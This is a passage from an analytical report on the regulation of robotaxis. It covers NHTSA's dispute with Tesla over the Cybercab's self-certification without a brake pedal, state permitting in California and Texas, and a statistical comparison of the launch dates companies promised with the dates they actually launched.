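| 110, tires | A tire information placard on the driver's side | The placard goes on the left side | Proposed |
| 135, brakes | A foot control for the main brakes | No manual brake control needed | Proposed on June 26, 2026 |
| 108, lighting | Turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, among others | Removes outdated requirements | Proposed; comments closed on November 25, 2026 |
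| 101, controls and displays | Controls and warning lights that a driver can reach and see | Not yet published | Announced |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a backup camera display | Not yet published | Announced |
| 126, stability control | A test performed by turning the steering wheel | Not yet published | Announced |
| 201 and 208, sun visors and labels | Padded visors and the airbag label they carry | Not yet published | Announced |

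None of the changes in the table was final on September 4, when NHTSA said existing standards remained in force and it hoped to finish the work in the coming months. No final rule is known to have followed, but the status of the older proposals in December is unconfirmed. The lighting change is very unlikely to be final, since PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* gives November 25 as the comment deadline.

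Omitting the gear display is easy to justify because a passenger who can't shift gears doesn't need to know which gear the car is in. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* argues that omitting the display won't affect safety.

Stability control is harder, because the requirement is useful and only the test depends on a driver's equipment. In the test, a machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other while the car travels at 50 miles per hour. One second after the wheel is straight again, the car must be rotating at no more than 35% of its peak rate. A computer could put the Cybercab through the same maneuver, but the test specifies the size of each turn in degrees of steering wheel rotation, so NHTSA would have to define it another way, such as by the angle of the front wheels.

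The brake proposal matters most to Tesla. It would remove the pedal requirement for vehicles designed to be driven only by an automated driving system (ADS), according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The agency first took comments until July 27, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and later allowed another 30 days.

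Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* explains that vehicles a person can still drive would have to keep all their manual controls. That could make temporary controls a problem for Tesla. If the company argues that the Cybercab complies today because a person can drive it with a pedal attached, it may have a harder time arguing later that the car was designed for an ADS alone.

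NHTSA expects that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once it finishes the new rules. Its list of standards to change doesn't include standard 205, on window glass, which is one of the eight in Zoox's exemption. The Cybercab could therefore benefit fully from the new rules, while Zoox might still have to change its glass or renew its exemption.

### The argument over the certificate

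Tesla can make a respectable case that the Cybercab is legal. Congress left certification to manufacturers, and many of the standards make little sense for a car that nobody drives. NHTSA accepts this in its proposals, writing of the windshield changes that defrosters and wipers don't serve the same safety need in a vehicle without manual controls (NHTSA, 2026). The standards also require less equipment than people tend to assume. NHTSA told Commercial Carrier Journal that none of them requires an accelerator pedal.

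Tesla could also argue that a company shouldn't be punished for breaking an unclear rule. NHTSA lost a case on this ground in 1998, when a federal appeals court ruled for Chrysler in a dispute over seat belt anchorages. The agency hadn't made clear how to position the test equipment, so Chrysler didn't have fair notice of what the standard required. A former senior NHTSA official told Roy that the agency "has not always won these cases."

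The argument is much weaker for brakes. Under Standard 135, service brakes, which are the ones used in normal driving, "shall be activated by means of a foot control." In its order, NHTSA reminded Tesla that a manufacturer can't certify that a vehicle without a foot-operated brake meets this requirement.

Tesla can't easily claim that it had no notice, either. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it could treat software as the "driver" under some standards, but that omitting the foot brake would require a new rule or an exemption. NHTSA then spent nearly three years disputing Zoox's certification of a vehicle without pedals. Its proposal to remove the foot brake requirement also implies that the requirement exists. Agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it, but Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warned manufacturers that the existing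 brake requirements apply until a final rule takes effect.

Temporary controls would answer the objection about the pedal but raise another. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops, but not private owners, from knowingly disabling safety equipment installed to meet a standard. Tesla would therefore break the law if it unclipped the pedal from a Cybercab in its own fleet, though a customer who did the same to their own car might not.

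Michael Brooks, executive director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told Roy that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply. His claim is too strong for requirements such as the gear display, where Tesla's reading is at least arguable. But a certificate covers every applicable standard, so Tesla has to be right about all of them, and on the public evidence it is probably wrong about the brakes.

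Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Lyft, argued in Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla because NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for an ADS. Without such requirements, critics of Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, without the radar and laser sensors that Zoox uses, can't cite a federal standard that it violates. But the dispute over the certificate is about missing equipment, and the Zoox decision gives Tesla no way to avoid the foot brake requirement.

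### What NHTSA can do now

NHTSA can make an initial decision that the Cybercab violates a standard, give Tesla a chance to respond, and then order a recall. Tesla could contest the order in court. In a recall, a manufacturer must repair or replace the vehicle or refund the buyer. The usual remedy for a robotaxi is a software update, which couldn't add a brake pedal. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to seek a court order stopping further sales.

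Federal law separately forbids a company from issuing a certificate it has reason to know is false or misleading in an important respect. Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer the special order fully and truthfully, according to Electrek's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026).

Fines alone would be a weak deterrent. If each car counted as one violation, at the maximum of $27,874, Tesla would owe about $28 million for 1,000 Cybercabs and would reach the $139 million cap at about 5,000. At 100,000 cars, the capped fine would be about $1,390 per car, and Musk has said the car will sell for less than $30,000. Roy puts Tesla's market value at $1.4 trillion, about 10,000 times the cap.

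Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Roy that Tesla could "flood the market" with Cybercabs while regulators spent years resolving the dispute. The Zoox case supports his view of the timing. If Tesla's case took as long, it would end in August 2029.

If NHTSA finished the brake rule long before then, new Cybercabs could comply with it. The cars already built would still have been certified under the old standard, but NHTSA would find it hard to justify recalling them for lacking a pedal it no longer required. The law also allows Tesla to petition the agency to excuse the violation as having no real effect on safety.

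Tesla has some reason to expect cooperation from NHTSA. Axios reported that on an earnings call, Moravy described "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator and said Tesla had been open with the agency about the Cybercab for years. But NHTSA has moved faster with Tesla than it did with Zoox. It opened a formal inquiry into Zoox about eight months after the company announced its certification, and one into Tesla on the first day of service.

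NHTSA can also act on bad driving, whatever it decides about the certificate. Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, lists three other investigations of Tesla. The first is about crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. The second is about cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and the third is about late crash reports. The first two mostly involve cars that had a person responsible for supervising the software.

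On October 9, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four reports and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Musk's promises and the Austin launches

Musk has been giving dates for Tesla robotaxis since an investor event in April 2019. He made most of the later promises in the table at product launches or on investor calls.

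| Date of promise | What Musk promised | Launch stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 22, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Paid service across metropolitan areas | No robotaxi service until 2025 |
| April 2022 | Volume production in 2024 of a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals | None; a production target | Production began in April 2026 |
| October 2024 | Ride-hailing for the public in Texas and California in 2025 | Paid public rides, with driverless operation as the aim | Began in both states in 2025, with Tesla staff in every car |
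| January 29, 2025 | A paid service in Austin in June 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat or supervising from inside | Paid public driverless rides | Paid rides began on June 22, 2025, with monitors aboard |
| July 23, 2025 | Autonomous rides for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Paid service across metropolitan areas | Missed; service only in Austin and the Bay Area |
| October 22, 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | Paid public driverless rides | First public rides without monitors in January 2026 |
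| January 2026 | Robotaxis "very widespread" in the United States by the end of 2026 | Paid service across metropolitan areas | Austin and five other cities in Texas and Florida by September |

In the first Austin rides, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of a Model Y, an ordinary Tesla SUV with a steering wheel. The employee could stop the car but couldn't easily steer it. Tesla invited the first riders and charged them a flat $4.20. It began charging fares in June, as promised, but it had also promised to do so without supervision inside the car.

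Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026, but in September Roy reported that some of the company's Model Y robotaxis still had human backup drivers. Only some of Tesla's trips in Texas and Florida are therefore driverless, and the total number of cities it serves is a poor guide to how many driverless rides it provides.

In July, Tesla said that employee rides in the Cybercab at its Texas factory were "starting soon." Popa (2026) points out in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story* that several outlets wrongly reported this as a launch. On September 3, Tesla opened driverless Cybercab rides to everyone in Austin. NHTSA calls this a commercial deployment, but Tesla executives described their pricing plans without saying whether they had started charging.

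Musk has often added that his dates depend on regulators. That caveat is fair for California, but it doesn't explain the delay in Austin. Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017 without requiring a state permit, and a Model Y needs no federal exemption. Tesla could have removed its monitors in June 2025 if it had thought the cars were ready. Keeping them was the safer choice, and it suggests that the software needed another seven months before even a small number of cars could run without them.

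Tesla also said on its earnings call of October 21, 2026 that it would try to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, and that customers' cars would drive themselves without supervision by the middle of 2027. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, noted the gap between the two dates. A customer who received a Cybercab in December would own a car with no manual controls and no software approved for them to use. Moravy said that all the Cybercabs built so far were going to Tesla's own fleet.

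### Tesla's permits in California

Tesla holds a DMV permit for testing with a safety driver and a CPUC charter-party carrier permit issued in March 2025. As of early 2026, it had not applied to the DMV for driverless testing and was not in any of the CPUC's four autonomous vehicle programs. Whether it has applied for anything since is unconfirmed.

Tesla's Bay Area service is legally a car service with human drivers. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes systems that need constant human supervision, as Full Self-Driving does in this service. Tesla can therefore charge fares without a DMV deployment permit, but the miles don't count toward the 50,000 it needs before it can apply for driverless testing. The CPUC could also change the rules for the service, because its new rulemaking covers driver-assistance systems.

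A self-certified Cybercab would formally meet the DMV's condition on federal standards, because Tesla's certificate stands until Tesla withdraws it or NHTSA or a court rejects it. But the DMV must also be satisfied that the application is accurate and the vehicle is safe, and it can ask for more information. A federal audit of Tesla's certification is open, so the DMV has good reason to wait.

Tesla could at least test the Cybercab in California without settling whether it meets federal safety standards. A 2015 federal law lets carmakers that were already selling certified vehicles at the time test cars that don't meet the standards, as long as they don't sell those cars afterwards. Tesla qualifies, but Zoox doesn't because it had no certified vehicles on sale in 2015. The DMV accepts this exception for driverless testing, but Tesla couldn't charge fares under it.

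Tesla would be sensible to start with the Model Y, which has a seat and controls for a safety driver, and add the Cybercab later. The DMV would then require at least 25,000 more test miles for the Cybercab. Even with the Model Y alone, a paid driverless service would probably not start until late 2027 or 2028. If Tesla started testing on December 7, 2026, and drove the required miles in 34 days, as a fleet of 50 cars could, and the CPUC then took as long as it did with Cruise, the first fare would come in early August 2027. That estimate allows no time for the DMV's reviews.

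The DMV would also want evidence that Tesla hasn't made public. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Roy that no public information suggests Tesla is close to safely deploying a vehicle without conventional controls in a wide range of conditions. Tesla replies that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than human drivers and that its Austin service has had no fatal accidents. Because fatal crashes are rare, their absence in a small fleet is weak evidence of safety.

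### Why Tesla started in Texas

Texas requires much less than California does before a company can carry passengers. It required no permit for driverless cars until May 28, 2026. Since then, under a state law passed in 2025, companies have needed a single authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles.

| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| State approval for driverless rides | One authorization, based largely on the company's own statements | DMV permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment |
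| Minimum test miles | None | 100,000 for light vehicles |
| Federal standards | The company states that its vehicles comply with federal law | The company certifies compliance or shows an exemption |
| Permission to charge fares | A ride-hailing license | A CPUC driverless deployment permit, which requires a vote |
| City veto | None | None, except at airports |

The Texas system lets companies start sooner, but the state learns less about their driving beforehand. The state relies mostly on intervening after something goes wrong, and can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

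The size of the Cybercab fleet is uncertain even in Texas. Condon reported that Tesla put dozens of the cars on Austin's streets on the first day, while NHTSA wrote of a "small number" in service. NHTSA estimates that its audit covers 1,000 cars, but that figure doesn't show how many carry passengers. Its school zone file gives the same estimate for Tesla's Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis combined, so the two figures can't both be exact counts.

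Texas, like California, requires driverless cars to comply with federal safety standards. If NHTSA rejected the Cybercab's certificate, Tesla could lose the legal basis for the service it already runs in Austin as well as its route into California.

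## Announced launch dates compared with actual ones

A list of well-known missed dates, such as Elon Musk's, can't show how late robotaxis usually launch. Bold promises that failed are easy to find years later, while a service that opened in the month its owner announced may have left only a short local news item. A fair comparison therefore needs a rule for choosing promises, set before anyone calculates the delays.

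### Which promises count

The table of promises below lists public statements in which a company, founder or senior executive set a deadline for a recognizable launch stage of a robotaxi service. It includes only deadlines that had passed by December 5, 2026. If a company repeated a goal or only changed its date, the table uses the first clear version. A deadline given only as a year is counted as December 31 of that year, and "early 2026" as the end of March.

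The rule leaves out some failed predictions because they were not about a passenger service. Fortune reported in 2015 that Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving car project, had indicated that year that a car might be on sale in about four years. Motor Authority reported that BMW said it would have a fully autonomous car ready by 2021.

It also leaves out some successes. In October 2024, Musk promised public ride-hailing in Texas and California in 2025. Tesla delivered this with staff in the cars, but the promise didn't clearly specify a launch stage. In August 2026, Zoox announced that it would start charging fares in Las Vegas on August 10, Insurance Journal reported. It was charging by August 24, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox appears to have met that date, but it had already missed an earlier one for the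 same step.

### Google and Waymo

When California's governor signed the state's autonomous vehicle law at Google's headquarters on September 25, 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said people could "count on one hand the number of years" until they could experience the technology, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012). He said Google employees would try the cars within a year and the general public several years later. His prediction allowed at most five years, until September 2017.

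In the Associated Press story *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, Chea (2012) reported that Brin said at the same event that he expected autonomous vehicles to be commercially available within a decade, or by September 2022. The table uses the five-year forecast because it is based on a direct quote from Brin.

In April 2017, Waymo invited Phoenix residents to apply for its early rider program (Waymo, 2017). Pocket-lint reported that the rides were free and had a test driver at the wheel. That November, Waymo began testing on public roads in the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat (Waymo, 2017). Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said the company was working on opening a commercial service to the public, but the remarks it quoted didn't include a date.

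In a joint announcement with Waymo in March 2018, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said that Waymo would launch a self-driving service for the public "later this year." Krafcik repeated the promise at Google's developer conference in May. VentureBeat reported that anyone in Phoenix would be able to download the app and order a car, and that Waymo wouldn't require a person in the driver's seat.

Waymo launched a commercial service, Waymo One, that December. It was open at first to hundreds of people from the early rider program, and trained drivers supervised the cars, according to Waymo (2018). The company said it had already given some early riders fully driverless rides. The Star (2020) dates driverless rides for a few hundred selected people, who had signed non-disclosure agreements, to the summer of 2019.

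On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to all Waymo One members and said it would admit more people through the app over the following weeks (Waymo, 2020). Until then, only 5–10% of its rides that year had been driverless. October 2020, 22 months after the end of 2018, is the first date that fits what Krafcik described.

The announcement with Jaguar also mentioned up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production and a potential million trips a day. Waymo had nearly 4,000 vehicles in September 2026. The table omits these figures because "up to" and "potential" are weak commitments and fleet size isn't a launch stage.

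### Ford and Lyft

On August 16, 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said the company would have a fully autonomous vehicle ready for ride-hailing by 2021. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that sales to consumers would come later. Ford's announcement described a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, available "in high volumes." Ford has never put such a vehicle into service.

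A month later, John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and president, predicted in an essay on the future of city transport that within five years an autonomous fleet would provide "the majority of Lyft rides across the country," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*. Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, dates the forecast to September 18, which makes the deadline September 2021.

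Zimmer also said that cars on fixed routes could appear as early as 2017, and cars on flexible routes, driving at less than 25 miles per hour, as soon as 2018, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016). Because these were the earliest possible dates, a later launch would not have missed them. He expected autonomous cars to handle all of Lyft's rides within ten years. That deadline passed in September 2026, and Lyft still had human drivers the following month, when some rallied outside the CPUC.

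### Launches that came on time

Urmson made a more cautious forecast in June 2019, after co-founding the self-driving systems developer Aurora. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes a Slate interview in which Urmson expected small-scale deployment, with "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles," within five years. That happened at least seven months early. By November 2023, Cruise alone had recalled 950 vehicles, and Waymo was running driverless services in Phoenix and San Francisco. The forecast was easier to meet than the others because deployment by any company in any city would count.

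Waymo's recent city openings are probably the best examples of kept launch promises. It opened in Dallas in February 2026 and in San Antonio around the same time or later that year. It opened in San Diego on September 1, less than three weeks after the CPUC's approval, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). The next day, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Denver and Tampa were opening too, bringing the total to 14 cities.

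The dates Waymo first promised for these five cities are unconfirmed, so the table omits those openings. This may overstate how late the industry's launches have been. A later calculation shows how much including them could change the result.

### Eleven promises

Slips are measured in calendar months, from the target month to the month the company reached the stage. For promises still unfulfilled, slips are counted to the end of November 2026 and marked with a plus sign because they are minimums. The last column shows the actual time from the statement to the launch divided by the promised time. For example, General Motors promised that Cruise's service would launch in 25 months, but it took 55, so the ratio is 2.2.

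| Speaker | Statement | Launch stage promised | Target | Reached | Slip (months) | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Sept. 2012 | Public driverless rides, paid or free | Sept. 2017 | Oct. 2020 | 37 | 1.6 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | Aug. 2016 | Paid public driverless rides, without manual controls | Dec. 2021 | Not reached by December 2026 | 59+ | 1.9+ |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | Sept. 2016 | Paid service across metropolitan areas | Sept. 2021 | Not reached by December 2026 | 62+ | 2.0+ |
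| General Motors, for Cruise | Nov. 2017 | Paid public driverless rides | Dec. 2019 | June 2022 | 30 | 2.2 |
| Waymo, with Jaguar Land Rover | March 2018 | Paid public driverless rides | Dec. 2018 | Oct. 2020 | 22 | 3.4 |
| Zoox | Sept. 2018 | Paid public driverless rides in San Francisco | Dec. 2020 | Not reached by December 2026 | 71+ | 3.6+ |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | Paid service across metropolitan areas, with a million cars | Dec. 2020 | Not reached by December 2026 | 71+ | 4.5+ |
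| Chris Urmson, Aurora | June 2019 | Paid public driverless rides, with at least a few hundred cars industry-wide | June 2024 | By Nov. 2023 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Jan. 2025 | Paid public driverless rides in Austin | June 2025 | Jan. 2026 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | July 2025 | Paid service across metropolitan areas, for half the US population | Dec. 2025 | Not reached by December 2026 | 11+ | 3.2+ |
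| Zoox | Dec. 2025 | Paid public driverless rides in Las Vegas | March 2026 | Aug. 2026 | 5 | 2.7 |

Cruise's target also appears in The Robot Report. The last row comes from *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025). Zoox also said then that it would start charging for rides in the San Francisco Bay Area later in 2026. That deadline is a few weeks away, but Zoox will very probably miss it because it still lacks the CPUC's approval.

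### The median, with unfinished promises included

Six of the eleven promises have been fulfilled, a median of 14.5 months late. This median is too low for the whole group because it excludes the five unfulfilled promises, which include the four longest delays.

Counting the unmet promises as if they were met in November 2026 gives a median delay of 30 months, which could still be too low. Tesla's promise to serve half the US population counts as only 11 months late because its deadline was recent, and its final delay is unknown.

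The median delay for these eleven promises will be between 30 and 37 months, although five are still unfinished. Four of those five are already at least 59 months late, so they will stay in the upper half however long they take. The exact median depends on the fifth, Tesla's. It will be 30 months if Tesla reaches its goal within 30 months of the deadline, 37 if Tesla takes 37 months or more or never gets there, and Tesla's own delay if that falls in between.

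Statisticians call an unfinished case like this "censored" and usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share of promises still unfulfilled after each length of delay. The method counts a censored promise only for the time it could be observed. Here the estimated share is 62% after 22 months, 52% after 30 months and 42% after 37 months. The estimated median delay is 37 months, when the share first falls below half.

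The median lead-time ratio is between 2.4 and 3.4, with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 2.7, so the typical launch in the table took at least 2.4 times as long as its promoter had announced.

Zoox began charging fares in Las Vegas five months late and Tesla began driverless rides in Austin seven months late, compared with a 30-month delay for Cruise. But Zoox had announced its date only about three months ahead, and Tesla about five. The actual wait was 2.7 times the promised wait for Zoox and 2.4 times for Tesla, slightly worse than Cruise's 2.2. The shorter delays are therefore weak evidence that companies have become better at setting dates.

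### What changes when "launch" means less

Some of the delays shrink or disappear if an easier stage counts as a launch. Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas on September 10, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches Zoox robotaxi service with free rides in Las Vegas* (2025). That was three months before its promised date for paid rides. Under the loosest definition, which counts rides with a test driver, Brin's deadline was also met, because Waymo was already giving such rides to members of the public in April 2017.

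| What counts as a launch | Promises kept on time | Median slip |
|---|---|---|
| The stage promised | 1 of 11 | 30 to 37 months |
| Free driverless rides as well, even for selected riders | 3 of 11 | 15 to 21 months |
| Rides with a safety driver or monitor as well | 5 of 11 | 11 to 21 months |

If free rides count as a launch, the launch dates are December 2018 for both Google promises, September 2021 for Cruise and November 2025 for Zoox in San Francisco. By that measure, Waymo met its 2018 promise on time. If rides with a safety driver or monitor count too, Brin's promise and Tesla's promise for Austin were also met on time. Tesla and Lyft missed their size targets even if every supervised car counts. The result for Ford doesn't change either, because it promised a vehicle with no wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use.

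The strict definition is the fairest for judging what a company said. Krafcik said in May 2018 that Waymo wouldn't require anyone in the driver's seat, so a service with drivers in that seat didn't fulfill the promise. But a looser definition can be right for other purposes. Brin's 2012 prediction, for example, was a good guide to when the public could first try a self-driving car.

Counting a service as launched only when it opens to everyone would push back the dates of even the successful launches. Waymo opened in Dallas to people on an interest list in February 2026, and to everyone on August 4, according to that day's entry in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Nearly 150,000 people had ridden by then, so it would be odd to say the service hadn't launched. In San Diego, the gap between limited and full opening was about six weeks. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego*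 (Aere, 2026) described the company as ready in August, before it had taken its first public riders there. Waymo opened the service to everyone on October 14, according to that day's entry in *From the road* (2026).

### How much eleven cases can show

The range of 30 to 37 months is exact for these eleven promises, but the median slip for robotaxi promises in general is much less certain. If the eleven were a random sample, each would have an even chance of falling below that general median. The chance that no more than two would fall below it is 67 in 2,048, or 3.3%, and the chance that no more than two would fall above it is the same. The interval from the third-smallest slip to the third-largest, which runs from seven months to at least 62, would therefore have about a 93% chance of containing the general median.

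Even that wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the promises aren't a random sample and aren't independent of one another. Musk made three of them and Zoox two. The same event in Phoenix fulfilled both Brin's promise and Waymo's. Ford and Lyft chose 2021 within five weeks of each other, so their failures may reflect one shared mistake. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* noted that other companies were naming 2021 at the time too.

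Different reasonable choices move the median a long way:

- **Using the Associated Press version of Brin's forecast** makes it punctual and lowers the range to between 22 and 30 months.
- **Counting only each company's first promise**, with Google and Waymo as one company, leaves seven promises and raises the median to at least 59 months.
- **Adding Waymo's five city openings of 2026**, on the assumption that all five were on time, lowers it to between 9 and 14.5 months.

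The assumption about Waymo's cities is generous, and all five openings extended a service that already worked elsewhere. Most of the long delays involve a company's first driverless service or a very large one. A single median for promised expansions and these more ambitious launches doesn't describe either group well.

The table suggests that companies usually launched first services and met ambitious targets years late, if at all. It doesn't justify adding a fixed delay, such as 33 months, to any announced date, and it has too few comparable cases to show whether companies' dates are becoming more reliable.

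## What the delays teach about forecasting automated transport

At least four things could explain why the first robotaxi services arrived years late. Engineers may have needed longer than they expected to make the software handle rare driving situations well. Agencies may have been slow, companies may have had reasons to announce early dates, and planners may have ignored how similar projects had gone. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions, so the dated cases can help separate them.

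### Rare driving situations

If rare situations were the main problem, cars would drive well in demonstrations years before companies removed the safety driver, and delays would also occur where no agency was blocking a launch.

Delays in Phoenix and Austin suggest that permits were not the only obstacle. Waymo began testing in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat in November 2017, so it evidently had the permission it needed, but it took almost three more years to open driverless rides to all its customers there. Tesla kept safety monitors in its Austin cars for seven months, although Texas required no permit.

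*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* calls this the "long-tail" problem, in which unusual situations make each further gain in reliability harder. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles. Zoox's test cars, which drove about 67,000 autonomous miles in San Francisco in 2019, would have had a 6.5% chance of meeting it at least once. The 100,000 test miles that California now requires would give a 9.5% chance. Waymo, at more than 15 million miles a month, would meet it about 15 times a month. A small fleet can therefore look ready because it has not yet met the situations that will cause trouble.

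Some situations are difficult only because of their scale. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for help at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A test with one broken traffic light would not have revealed the problem.

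Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that better AI is not enough to deploy cars safely at scale, because nobody can click "refresh" after a mistake on the road (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He was also criticizing competitors who rely on a single AI system for the whole driving task, so Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument, but the company's own record supports it.

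Rare driving situations don't explain Zoox's last delay in Las Vegas. The company gave free driverless rides there for 11 months before charging, and the driving is the same whether or not the passenger pays.

### Slow approvals

If agencies caused most of the delay, companies with finished services would have spent most of the lost time waiting for decisions on their applications. The table breaks down one period for each of two companies. Zoox's period runs from the end of 2020, its original target for a commercial launch, to its first fares in Las Vegas. Waymo's runs from the DMV's approval of its larger territory to its first public rides in San Diego.

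| Case | Period | Length | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Target date until NHTSA questioned its self-certification | 20 months | Zoox |
| Zoox | Dispute over the certification | 35 months | Both |
| Zoox | Commercial exemption application pending | 11 months | NHTSA |
| Zoox | Exemption until first fare | Less than a month | Zoox and Nevada |
| Waymo | DMV approval until its letter to the CPUC | 68 days | Waymo |
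| Waymo | First staff review | 93 days | CPUC |
| Waymo | Answering the staff's questions | 14 days | Waymo |
| Waymo | Second staff review | 91 days | CPUC |
| Waymo | CPUC approval until first public riders | 18 days | Waymo |

Zoox was about 56 months late before it applied for the exemption it needed. The 11 months NHTSA then took were a sixth of the total delay. It would be too harsh to blame the agency for the whole certification dispute as well, which would raise its share to more than two-thirds, because Zoox chose to certify a vehicle without a brake pedal and didn't drive it on public roads until five months after NHTSA's first questions.

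Waymo's case is much stronger evidence against the regulators. The CPUC accounted for 184 of the 284 days, or 65%, and Waymo had riders in San Diego less than three weeks after the approval. The service was nearly ready while the company waited. The R Street Institute complains about this kind of delay in California's permitting.

Slow approvals therefore explain months of delay for a company with a working service. They can explain a few years of delay for a vehicle without manual controls, as with GM's undecided petitions. But they don't explain why Cruise postponed its 2019 launch, because Cruise said it needed more testing and its cars then had steering wheels.

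Industry executives have also changed their minds about the main obstacle. In McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, a 2021 survey of 75 executives, 60% named regulation as the greatest bottleneck. In the 2025 survey, reported in McKinsey's *Where to next?*, high costs were the main complaint, and regulation and liability ranked in the middle. Respondents expected an urban robotaxi to need more than $3 billion of software investment before it was ready for the market. Cost is a fifth explanation, and it fits GM's decision to close Cruise's robotaxi business better than the other four.

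### Reasons to announce early dates

Announcing an early launch date can attract investors, staff and partners, and the company may face few consequences for missing it. If this incentive were the main cause of the missed dates, the dates given to investors would be especially inaccurate, and people with nothing to gain from an early date would have expected later launches.

The first prediction holds up fairly well. GM gave its 2019 date to investors, and Musk announced a million robotaxis at an investor event. But Waymo and Zoox were also years late with dates they gave elsewhere.

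The second prediction does worse. In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans from Fiat Chrysler. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), Timothy B. Lee, who was covering the industry as a journalist and not selling cars, recalls that the news excited him because he believed large-scale commercial service was close.

Amateur forecasters made the same mistake in a tournament that rewarded only accuracy. *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) reports that the crowd started out optimistic on six of eight questions about autonomous vehicles. For example, after Cruise announced plans to test in New York City, forecasters gave a 70% chance that GM would do so before April 2018, but it didn't. Their estimate stayed at about 70% until the end of 2017, then fell to around 35% in the first half of January and gradually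 to zero by the deadline.

Companies spent money as if they believed their own launch dates. Cruise built hundreds of Origins before it had permission to use them in a paid service, which suggests the dates were not just meant to impress investors. Incentives probably influenced which dates companies published, but only their internal schedules could show whether executives believed them.

### Neglect of similar projects

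In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of planning a project from its own details and ignoring how long similar ones took. In an experiment published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took more than 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted.

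Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to start from the results of comparable cases, known as a reference class, and then adjust for what is special about the new one. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned this into a procedure for large transport projects, and the British government adopted it in 2004. Under that guidance, a planner who wanted an 80% chance of keeping a rail project within budget added 57% to the estimated cost, while one who accepted an even chance added 40%.

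If robotaxi planners ignored the record of similar projects, they would keep making the same error, and anyone who learned from past delays would forecast better. Musk's repeated promises fit the first prediction, and Chris Urmson's forecasts fit the second. Urmson's 2015 forecast that a car would be on sale in about four years failed, but his more modest 2019 forecast came true early.

The explanation is less fair to the people who set dates before 2018. They had no earlier robotaxi launches to learn from, and it wasn't obvious which other projects to use instead. A robotaxi resembles both a new phone app, which reaches the market quickly, and a new aircraft, which takes many years.

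Of the four explanations, rare driving situations best account for the long delays before a first driverless service. Once the cars can drive, approvals explain much of the remaining wait, particularly for vehicles without manual controls. The explanation that forecasters neglected earlier delays is most convincing for promises made since about 2020, when they had a record to consult.

### Why steps in series defeat confident dates

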